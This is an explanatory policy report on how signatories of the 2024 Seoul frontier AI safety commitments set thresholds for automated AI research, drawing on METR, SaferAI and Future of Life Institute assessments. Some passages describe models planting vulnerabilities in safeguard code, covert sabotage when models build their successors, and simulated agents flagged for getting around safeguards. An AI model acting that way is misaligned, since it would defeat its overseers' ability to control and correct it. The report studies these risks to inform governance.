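# How Signatories of the Seoul AI Safety Commitments Cover the Automation of AI Research

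## What the Seoul commitments ask and why research automation is a test of them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later. The latest additions to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were made on 7 February 2025.

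Each signatory of the Seoul commitments mainly promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A framework sets out how a company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The promise is voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

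Most of the risks in these frameworks involve someone outside the company misusing a model. In AI research automation, by contrast, the company's own staff use AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, which speeds up AI development. How signatories handle this risk depends first on the Seoul text, which leaves them a great deal of discretion.

### What a signatory promises

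*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, signatories assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what a model can do, the context in which they build and run it, and how well its safeguards work.

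Paragraph II contains the main requirements. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", checks whether a model has breached them, and monitors how close a model has come. It also commits to explaining how it chose the thresholds and giving specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should take input on the thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

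Under paragraph III the company explains how its safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds. Paragraph IV deals with a model that reaches one. The company may go on developing and deploying only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". (How firms turned this into halt clauses of their own is a separate matter.)

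The other paragraphs are more administrative. Signatories commit to keep improving their methods (V), assign people and resources to the job (VI), publish how they are doing (VII), and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks (VIII). Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company should still share the detail with trusted actors such as its home government.

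The commitments do not list the "severe risks" that signatories promised to deal with, and each signatory decides which risks those are. Each also decides whether to base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model runs, or other relevant factors. The main formal condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

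Governments at the same summit were more specific. On 22 May, twenty-seven countries and the European Union named two capabilities that could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. One was meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability to evade human oversight, through manipulation and deception or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. The list did not include research automation either, and it did not bind the companies.

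Signatories have used this freedom differently. In the versions that METR compared, G42 tracked biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Cohere tracked malicious use and harmful outputs, including insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Google DeepMind had five risk domains, including harmful manipulation. Firms that cover the same harm may also measure different things. Amazon's threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons is based on whether a model has the ability to guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. xAI's is based on the model's behaviour, which should be to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

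The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A smaller signatory whose models trail the leaders by a year could therefore argue in good faith that it has nothing to assess.

### Why research automation counts as a severe risk

Language models already do some AI research tasks routinely. METR lists writing synthetic training data, designing reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour while it learns) and general programming. Under full automation, AI systems would also choose the questions, run and interpret the experiments, and train the next model. Better models would then do better research, which would produce better models, a loop many people call recursive self-improvement.

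Two separate worries attach to this, and frameworks tend to pick up one or the other.

The first is speed. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities at intervals, and people need time to run the tests, read the results and build safeguards. Suppose it tests every six months and AI doubles the pace of progress. What used to be a year's progress will then happen between one test and the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* points to economic models with a much larger speedup, in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. A safeguard against, say, advice on making pathogens may then be ready only after the company has built a model that can give it. Amazon says it includes the risk because automated research could hasten models that pose greater weapons and cyberattack dangers.

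The other worry is that people could lose control of AI systems. When AI agents write the training code, prepare the data and build the tests for their successors, people review a shrinking share of what goes into a model and understand less of why it behaves as it does. A model with aims of its own could exploit this. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, has a research category for models that undermine safeguards, and one of its examples is a model planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code over time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists models that autonomously create or improve other models under loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

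Progress could outrun safeguards even in a laboratory whose models do exactly what their users tell them, and people could lose control even in a laboratory that moves no faster than its rivals. The two risks therefore need separate measurements. A company that cares about speed will want to measure the pace of its own research, while one that cares about control will look at what its models do when nobody is checking.

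### How it differs from a weapons risk

Companies have a settled set of defences against malicious outsiders who would use a model to help make weapons. They train the model to refuse, filter its answers, restrict who may use it, and guard its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) against theft. Guarding the weights also helps with research automation, since a thief could automate research too. The other defences do very little when a company's own engineers use its model to build the next one, because they are doing what the company wants and need not have bad intentions.

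Research automation also differs in timing because it arises from internal use, meaning a company's use of its model before or without public release. A check at release comes too late for that. Yet British officials presented the commitments largely as checks on release and on misuse. When the UK government announced them, it gave "the risk of misuse of technology by bad actors" as its example of what the frameworks would examine. The next day, Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, described the companies' part as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

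The text is broader than Donelan's description. It covers development as well as deployment, and paragraph I extends to training. But the text does not define "deploy", so each company decides for itself whether giving thousands of copies of a model to its own researchers counts as deployment.

Signatories also want faster research, whereas none of them hopes to sell advice on nerve agents. Amazon writes in its framework that automating AI research could speed up both capabilities that help solve global challenges and the development of dangerous models. A threshold on research automation requires a company to decide in advance when one of its most valuable internal tools has become too risky to use without new protections.

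A company could still reasonably leave research automation out of its framework. Faster research can harm people only indirectly, through a weapon, a cyberattack or some other harm, and a company that tests every model for those harms has arguably covered the risk. On this view, automation is an enabling capability that matters because it makes the listed harms possible, and it needs no threshold of its own. Meta took roughly this position in the framework METR compared. The argument is sound as long as the tests keep up with the models, but the worry about speed is that they may not. It also does not cover control.

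Another gap affects companies that are not at the frontier. Paragraph IV covers what a signatory does when "their model or system" poses too much risk. A signatory with mediocre models can buy access to a competitor's excellent ones and use them to do its research. Because it applies its thresholds to its own models, the speed-up would not affect whether it crossed them until it had trained the improved models.

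### The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The three companies best known for their frontier models all had explicit thresholds when METR compared frameworks in December 2025, and the wordings here are from that date unless another is given. OpenAI had two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI gave two signs of this: an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, since the fast progress would already have happened by the time it appeared. Google DeepMind also had two thresholds. A model crossed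 the one for acceleration if its use had pushed AI progress substantially above historical rates. It crossed the one for automation if it could do the whole job of any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

Anthropic's two thresholds, as METR quoted them, were the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling (roughly, growth in training compute combined with gains in how efficiently a developer uses it). The company has since changed its policy, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that critics held this decision against the company. Anthropic still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if it observes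 or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026 it stated that it had met this threshold in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the American public. It based the statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and said that the statement did not rest on what it had observed in current ones.

### How far automation had come by November 2026

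METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group computes it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

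The number measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a capable newcomer who lacks a long-standing employee's context. It does not measure how long the agent works, which is usually far less time. An agent also does not have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take a person between ninety minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

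By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. On the original plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

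The clearest gains came on tasks with checkable answers, which make up only part of research. The same update also covered work that calls for judgement, Newsroom America reports. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold set at full automation requires a system that can pick a good research direction, which is close to what the models failed at. Models could reach an acceleration threshold without that ability, because a human researcher can move much faster with models doing the engineering while still making every important choice.

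The strongest evidence also concerns acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

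The estimate is uncertain enough to matter for anyone who wants to base a threshold on such a figure. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's staff would not have been surprised by any true value between 1.3 and 3. A company that set its threshold at a doubling of the pace could find itself above or below it depending on the method it chose.

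People who read the same report still drew firm conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed. Lifland and colleagues, who are professional AI forecasters, moved their expected date for an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to 2027. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down.

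Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text provides for this kind of reason, which will come up often with research automation because the best evidence that a company has sped up also shows how it did so.

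Anthropic's reporting shows the effect on what the public learns. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had markedly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares that statement with the private version of the same report, in which the company gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

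## Which frameworks name research automation and which leave it out

Twenty companies have made the Seoul commitments, and in December 2025 METR found that twelve of them had published frameworks. Six of the twelve frameworks set a threshold for research automation, while eleven, all but Cohere's, covered biological or chemical weapons. METR lists automated research among the three most common concerns in these frameworks, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the companies without a threshold are unlikely to have overlooked it.

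According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber capabilities and "advanced autonomous behaviour". The last category includes both a model that copies itself to other servers and a model that trains its successor. A company can cover one without the other, so this description makes coverage of research automation sound wider than it is.

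Five companies gave research automation its own threshold. Microsoft made it the top step on a scale of autonomy. Meta treated it as an enabling capability that its testers should allow for when they test a model for other harms. Naver and xAI tracked loss of control but had no research threshold, and Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA did not track the risk at all. The last column of the table gives the changes recorded up to 3 June 2026 in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The index covers only five of these twelve companies.

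| Treatment in December 2025 | Company | Risks in the framework | Changes by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own threshold | Amazon | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Not in the index |
| Own threshold | Anthropic | Weapons, automated AI research; cyber operations under study | New version from February 2026, with a threshold for automated research "in key domains" |
| Own threshold | Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | Version 3.1 (April 2026) has both research thresholds and a lower warning level for stealth |
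| Own threshold | Magic | Cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication, biological weapons | Not in the index |
| Own threshold | OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | None since April 2025 |
| Step on an autonomy scale | Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Not in the index |
| Enabling capability | Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | New framework (April 2026) adds loss of control |
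| Loss of control only | Naver | Loss of control, misuse | Not in the index |
| Loss of control only | xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | None since August 2025 |
| Absent | Cohere | Malicious use, harmful outputs | Not in the index |
| Absent | G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Not in the index |
| Absent | NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, mass discrimination | Not in the index |

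The three companies that revised their frameworks in 2026 all grouped research automation more closely with loss of control. Meta added loss of control as a risk domain, which now covers research automation. The index lists Google DeepMind's research thresholds under a joint heading with misalignment. Anthropic kept a research threshold in its main policy, but a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, puts automated research in one category with sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic revises its main policy so often that quotations from it need a version number. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May, and then version 3.4.

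### G42, Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver

G42 chose biological risks and cybersecurity from a longer list of candidates that included "autonomous operations in specialized fields". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote its account of how it chose. The company drew up the list through its own risk analysis, then refined it with METR and with SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the Stelling study. It ranked the candidates by their potential impact and by how feasible it would be to measure and monitor them.

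G42 says it may later add thresholds for large-scale manipulation and for "autonomous operation", by which it means AI systems that make unsupervised decisions with critical implications, particularly in fields such as healthcare and defence. Neither is aimed at models that do AI research, so research automation is missing even from the thresholds G42 may add. G42 says this list could change in response to near misses at G42 or elsewhere in the industry, recommendations from outside experts it trusts, and changes in industry standards. It considers additions at its scheduled internal reviews and at a yearly external review. One would expect a yearly reviewer to bring up news such as METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

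G42's current tests are unlikely to detect the automation of AI research incidentally. For biology, the company uses public question sets and, for deeper evaluation, compares a model's answers about weapons development with those of experts. For cybersecurity, it uses hacking exercises such as the public benchmark Cybench. A model that is good at machine-learning engineering will probably do well on hacking exercises too, since both need strong programming, but G42 could not tell from the score whether its own research had sped up.

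Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is the only company that mentions research automation in order to reject it as a basis for capability thresholds. Its framework describes an approach, common among its peers, in which a company sets thresholds for capabilities such as "the ability to perform autonomous research or facilitate biorisk". Cohere calls the risks behind such thresholds speculative. It considers the methods used to study how likely these capabilities are to arise and do harm immature, and says the studies often lack a clear threat model, a worked-out account of how the capability would lead to harm. For example, it argues that existing biorisk studies look at access to information but ignore the other steps needed to produce a weapon, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore limits itself to risks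 that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere starts from what its models do well and asks what could go wrong in a customer's setting, and how badly, rather than setting capability thresholds. For example, when a company's developers use a Cohere model to write code on servers that hold proprietary data, Cohere rates the chance that the model introduces a vulnerability as medium to high. It gives the potential harm the same rating, depending on the vulnerability and the data. It notes that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

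Under what Cohere calls its bright line for launches, a new model is acceptable if tests show no significant regressions compared with the versions the company has already launched. This is a sensible rule for a software supplier, but it cannot limit research automation, because a model far better at AI research than its predecessor passes as long as it has not become significantly worse at something else.

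NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* lists the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. The company assigns each model a risk category based on its capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. More autonomy raises the rating whether or not the model does AI research. An in-house research agent might well be placed in a high category, since it would be both capable and autonomous, but METR found no capability thresholds in the document.

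The framework from Naver, the South Korean internet company, has two headings, loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons, and no capability thresholds. It does have an unusually clear rule for when to test. Naver evaluates its models at set intervals and also when their performance has grown by a certain amount. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for evaluation frequency, second only to Anthropic's 100%. OpenAI and Amazon, which both have explicit research thresholds, got 0%. A rule that brings the next test forward when models improve quickly addresses the worry that progress will outrun the tests better than many thresholds do. Naver's framework is weaker on safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found only a few, none of them linked to a particular risk.

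### The signatories with no framework

METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other eight signatories. Six have published no safety framework: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, plus Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR puts IBM and Samsung in an intermediate category because they have published something, but not what the Seoul text asked for. Stelling and colleagues name the same six as having broken their promise.

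Mistral is the most important of the five non-Chinese companies because it is Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models. It had no framework on 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit, when the commitment fell due. The Future of Life Institute gave it the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the index, 0.33 out of 4.3, and the institute's experts criticized Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down frontier risk and sometimes dismissing it. Because Mistral has no framework, its column in the index's comparison of frameworks reproduces the Seoul text.

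Inflection AI, an American start-up, lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed the commitments. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi that publishes the Falcon models. The Future of Life Institute's index covers neither, so the evidence on them comes from the METR list and the Stelling study.

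IBM has a document titled *Trustworthy AI at Scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework*, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a governance report from November 2026. METR does not count it because IBM summarised its existing governance practices and did not set out how it would manage severe risks. That distinction is fair, since much of what a large supplier calls AI governance concerns ordinary product quality and has no bearing on a model that could speed up AI research.

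Samsung's *On-device AI Safety Framework* covers models that run on a phone or appliance rather than in a data centre. Models small enough to fit on a phone are among the least likely to automate AI research, so Samsung probably has the strongest reason of any signatory for leaving the subject out of that framework.

### How two groups scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company receives a score on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored each area first, and others reviewed the scores. Total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median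 of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Research automation has no separate score. The researchers treat it as an example of a loss-of-control risk, and it counts towards a criterion on whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature. Another criterion is whether the company justified what it left out. The table gives scores on both criteria, along with evaluation frequency and the total, in the same order as the table of treatments above.

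| Company | Coverage of known risks | Reasons for exclusions | Evaluation frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 50% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 75% | 18% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
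| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 0% | 16% |

The six companies with a threshold for automated AI research average 50% for coverage, and the other six average 27%. Individual scores don't reliably follow this pattern. Amazon has an explicit threshold and gets the same 25% as G42, which has none. xAI gets 50%, even though the researchers fault it elsewhere for leaving out automated research without giving a reason. Amazon lost marks for omitting manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological risks. The nuclear and radiological deduction appears to be a mistake, since Amazon's weapons category includes both.

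The weights make this matter even less to the total. Coverage is half of a sub-area that makes up 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so coverage counts for 5%. If Cohere went from its current 10% to covering every risk in the literature, including research automation, its total would rise by 4.5 points. So the totals barely reflect whether a framework covers research automation.

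The scores for exclusions are more informative because they assess the reasons given for leaving something out. G42 scored 25%, partly for naming the outside experts who helped it choose what to exclude and for having a procedure to reconsider those choices. Cohere scored 10%. It offers a fuller argument than G42, but it cites none of the studies it criticises and does not say what would change its position. Microsoft, Naver, xAI, Magic and Amazon scored 0%. SaferAI has an interest in these results, which the study discloses, because it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall, and part of its credit for naming outside experts is for having consulted SaferAI.

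Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks only whether a commitment is on paper. A company could therefore score well by setting a threshold too high to trigger in time, or by publishing a commitment and ignoring it. Their example of the second problem is xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's properties and test results). Conversely, a company with careful internal practice and a thin document would look worse than it is.

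The Future of Life Institute instead had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence sorted under 37 indicators, then averaged their letter grades. On safety frameworks, where risk identification is one of four indicators, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Meta's new framework received praise for more detailed risk identification. xAI fared worst on research automation. The index describes xAI's evaluations as having "gaping holes" because the company has published no data on its models' ability to do AI research, and recommends that it start testing for this.

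The index is harder to audit than the SaferAI study. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential and lets each expert decide how much weight to give the indicators, whereas Stelling and colleagues publish a reason for each of their 780 scores. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. These two count toward the overall grade but not the frameworks grade. Zhipu had not published a safety framework but got a D− in that category because the experts gave it some credit for the Chinese rules it operates under.

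The Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from the winter of 2025, examined how companies choose the risks on their lists. Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research" and described no formal method. OpenAI and Meta had nearly identical written criteria, which required a risk to be plausible, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and hard or impossible to undo. Using these criteria, OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of three categories it tracks, while Meta settled on cyberattacks and weapons. As Stelling and colleagues point out, neither company explains why the risks it excluded fail the test, so it is unclear which step of their reasoning led to the different lists.

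### Is it reasonable to leave it out?

Neither set of scores accounts for the strength of a company's models. The simplest defence of leaving out research automation is that the company does not train frontier models, which are the only models the Seoul text covers. If a company's best model cannot yet do a junior engineer's job, a threshold for replacing a research team will not affect any decision it makes this year. Writing thresholds and tests also takes expert time, and a small company might do more good by using that time to work on the problem of insecure code, which its customers already face.

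I take this defence seriously for Samsung's phone models, but it has a short shelf life for anyone who trains large ones.

 

On the recent trend that METR reports, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold a year. If a company stays exactly one year behind, its models can complete tasks only about an eighth as long as the leaders' models can, but in a year they will match what the leaders' models can do today. A threshold that looked absurd at one annual review could therefore be overdue by the next.

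Developers behind the frontier can also start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu, lists among the benefits of these models that developers can build on frontier capabilities with less computing power, capital and time. A developer who wants a research assistant benefits in the same way. Small companies can set a threshold for research automation too, as the coding start-up Magic has done.

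Cohere assesses risk only in its customers' settings, so its method misses the company's own use of AI. Cohere's staff could hand most of their research to a competitor's model, and no step in the published process would lead anyone to investigate.

A second defence, the enabling-capability argument, is that testing for the harms themselves is enough. This works only if the company tracks the harms that faster research would bring closer, has thresholds for them, and tests often enough to keep up. Cohere does not track weapons such as pathogens, so it cannot use this defence. NVIDIA tracks them but has no thresholds. Naver has a good testing rule but no thresholds to compare the results with. Meta had thresholds in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, but got 0% for evaluation frequency. G42 comes closest to meeting these conditions, with thresholds for two serious harms and 50%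 for frequency.

G42 and Meta could strengthen this defence by testing as Naver does, whenever performance has grown by a set amount as well as at fixed intervals. Their models would then change by the same amount between tests however fast the research goes. Faster research would still leave people fewer weeks to act on each result, but they would find out in time. This would do nothing about loss of control, which tests for weapons and hacking do not measure.

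Cohere itself defends the omission on the grounds that the threat models are immature. The Seoul text calls for thresholds that a company can tell it has breached, and research speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for instance, varies widely with the method of analysis. A threshold that cannot be measured reliably is a weak commitment. Companies with much longer frameworks reason the same way about risks that seem poorly understood to them. Anthropic considered highly persuasive models, consulted experts, and left them out of the 2025 version of its policy as "not yet sufficiently understood".

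The evidence has changed since Cohere wrote its framework. METR's estimate is rough, but it is based on a company's internal records. The acceleration of AI research now arguably meets Cohere's standard of risks that are measurable or observable today. Cohere has not said what evidence would be enough to include it.

Immaturity is also a better reason for not setting a precise threshold than for ignoring the subject. OpenAI has a list of "research categories" for risks that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that do not cause harm directly. Similarly, Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations in its 2025 policy, but it committed to testing for the ability and documenting any notable results. Cohere and G42 could treat research automation the same way with little extra work. Before each review, each company would have to find out how much of its own research is now done by AI systems,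 including systems bought from competitors, and whether the work has sped up.

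## Amazon, Microsoft and Magic: explicit thresholds for automated research

Amazon, Microsoft and Magic each wrote a threshold that explicitly covers AI research, unlike most signatories outside the three leading laboratories. The wording of each threshold determines how much of the company's research AI can take over before anyone has to act.

### Amazon's two conditions

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in February 2025. It contains three "Critical Capability Thresholds", for weapons, cyberattacks and "Automated AI R&D". A model reaches the research threshold when it is "capable of replacing human researchers" and can take frontier models that pose severe risks all the way from research to deployment without human help. Amazon's examples of severe risk are faster development of more dangerous weapons and of hacking methods.

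So the model must be able to do all of the work, and the resulting models must be dangerous.

The full-automation condition is very demanding. It covers deployment as well as research, so on a literal reading, a model that could invent, train and test its successor but could not manage the launch would fall short. "Replacing" excludes a model that makes every researcher ten times as productive but leaves them in their jobs. The condition also ignores pace and cost, so Amazon would not cross the threshold if its progress tripled while people still made a few of the decisions. The word "capable" means that Amazon cannot stay below the threshold just by keeping a person in a job that the model could do. However, someone would still have to show that the model could do the job, which is hard if it is never tried in that role.

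The severe-risk condition is ambiguous. On a broad reading, almost any full automation of frontier development meets it, because an AI that can build frontier models will eventually build dangerous ones. A narrow reading requires that the model be able to do research aimed at weapons or hacking, so a fully automated laboratory that produced ever better coding assistants would stay below the threshold.

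Amazon's framework gives some support to the broad reading, because its explanation of the threshold mentions "other severe risks". Amazon's own testers lean towards the narrow one. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe the domain as automated research "for severe risks such as CBRN and offensive security" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They conclude that the model cannot run research workflows "aimed at developing high-risk dual-use systems". On the narrow reading, the research threshold is in effect a second weapons threshold. The testers do warn that a cycle of models improving models could allow covert sabotage if the models were misaligned, but the threshold does not address that risk. Amazon defines critical capabilities as ones that could cause significant harm "if misused", a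 definition that poorly suits the case of a company's own engineers using its own model to do their jobs.

### How Amazon tested its Nova models

Amazon's main test for research automation is RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR built to compare AI agents with human experts. The agent gets a goal, partly written code and a limited computing budget, and works alone.

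Krishna and colleagues describe Nova Premier's work on three of the tasks. In one, it had to repair a 480-million-parameter language model with a corrupted embedding table, the part that turns words into numbers. It used error messages to work out the model's dimensions, correcting its guess of 12 layers to 13, but the model it submitted crashed during scoring. In another, it had to speed up a training script on four graphics processors without changing the result. It found sensible settings to change, but the paper gives no final score. In the third, it had to rewrite a language model using only a short list of permitted operations. After several repairs, the rewritten model ran and performed about as well as the one Nova Premier started from.

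The paper doesn't report an overall RE-Bench score or compare the model with the human experts. The three stories show some of the ways the model fails, but they don't give Amazon or anyone else a score to compare with the next model's.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations. In each, an AI agent invented a scenario in a field such as cybersecurity or data science and had several copies of the Nova model collaborate or compete on a research goal. Other models checked the transcripts for unsafe tool use, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the scenario's rules. They flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of the older Nova Pro agents. The share of scenarios with at least one flagged agent rose from 33% with Nova Pro to 56% with Nova Premier.

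Krishna and colleagues attribute the rise to the newer model's more complex interactions, and found on review that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. It is hard to see how it could have, since the simulations measure propensity and Amazon's threshold is about ability. A near-doubling in flagged behaviour would matter more for loss of control, which Amazon's framework doesn't cover.

METR staff read the full transcripts for six RE-Bench tasks, re-scored the work by hand, and found that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution. They also searched the simulation logs for early signs of sabotage, deception or gaming of the score, and found none. Amazon's content filters were on during those simulations and might have hidden something, so METR recommended repeating some simulations with the filters off. METR concluded that Nova Premier had not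 crossed the threshold, thought that better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change this, and advised Amazon to re-test periodically.

The next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), describes the same three tasks, again with no overall score. Nova 2.0 Lite found that the damaged and healthy models used different names for the embedding table. It copied the table across but failed because the sizes didn't match. By trial and error, it found a valid way to speed up the training script. On the task with restricted operations, it tried one design after another and overlooked the training step that a valid submission needed. It succeeded on one of the three tasks, and it wasn't obviously a better researcher than Nova Premier.

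The 2026 report's introduction lists multi-agent stress tests among Amazon's methods, but its section on research automation no longer includes results from these simulations, so readers cannot tell whether the share of flagged behaviour kept rising. Krishna and colleagues also did not report the repeat with filters off that METR had recommended.

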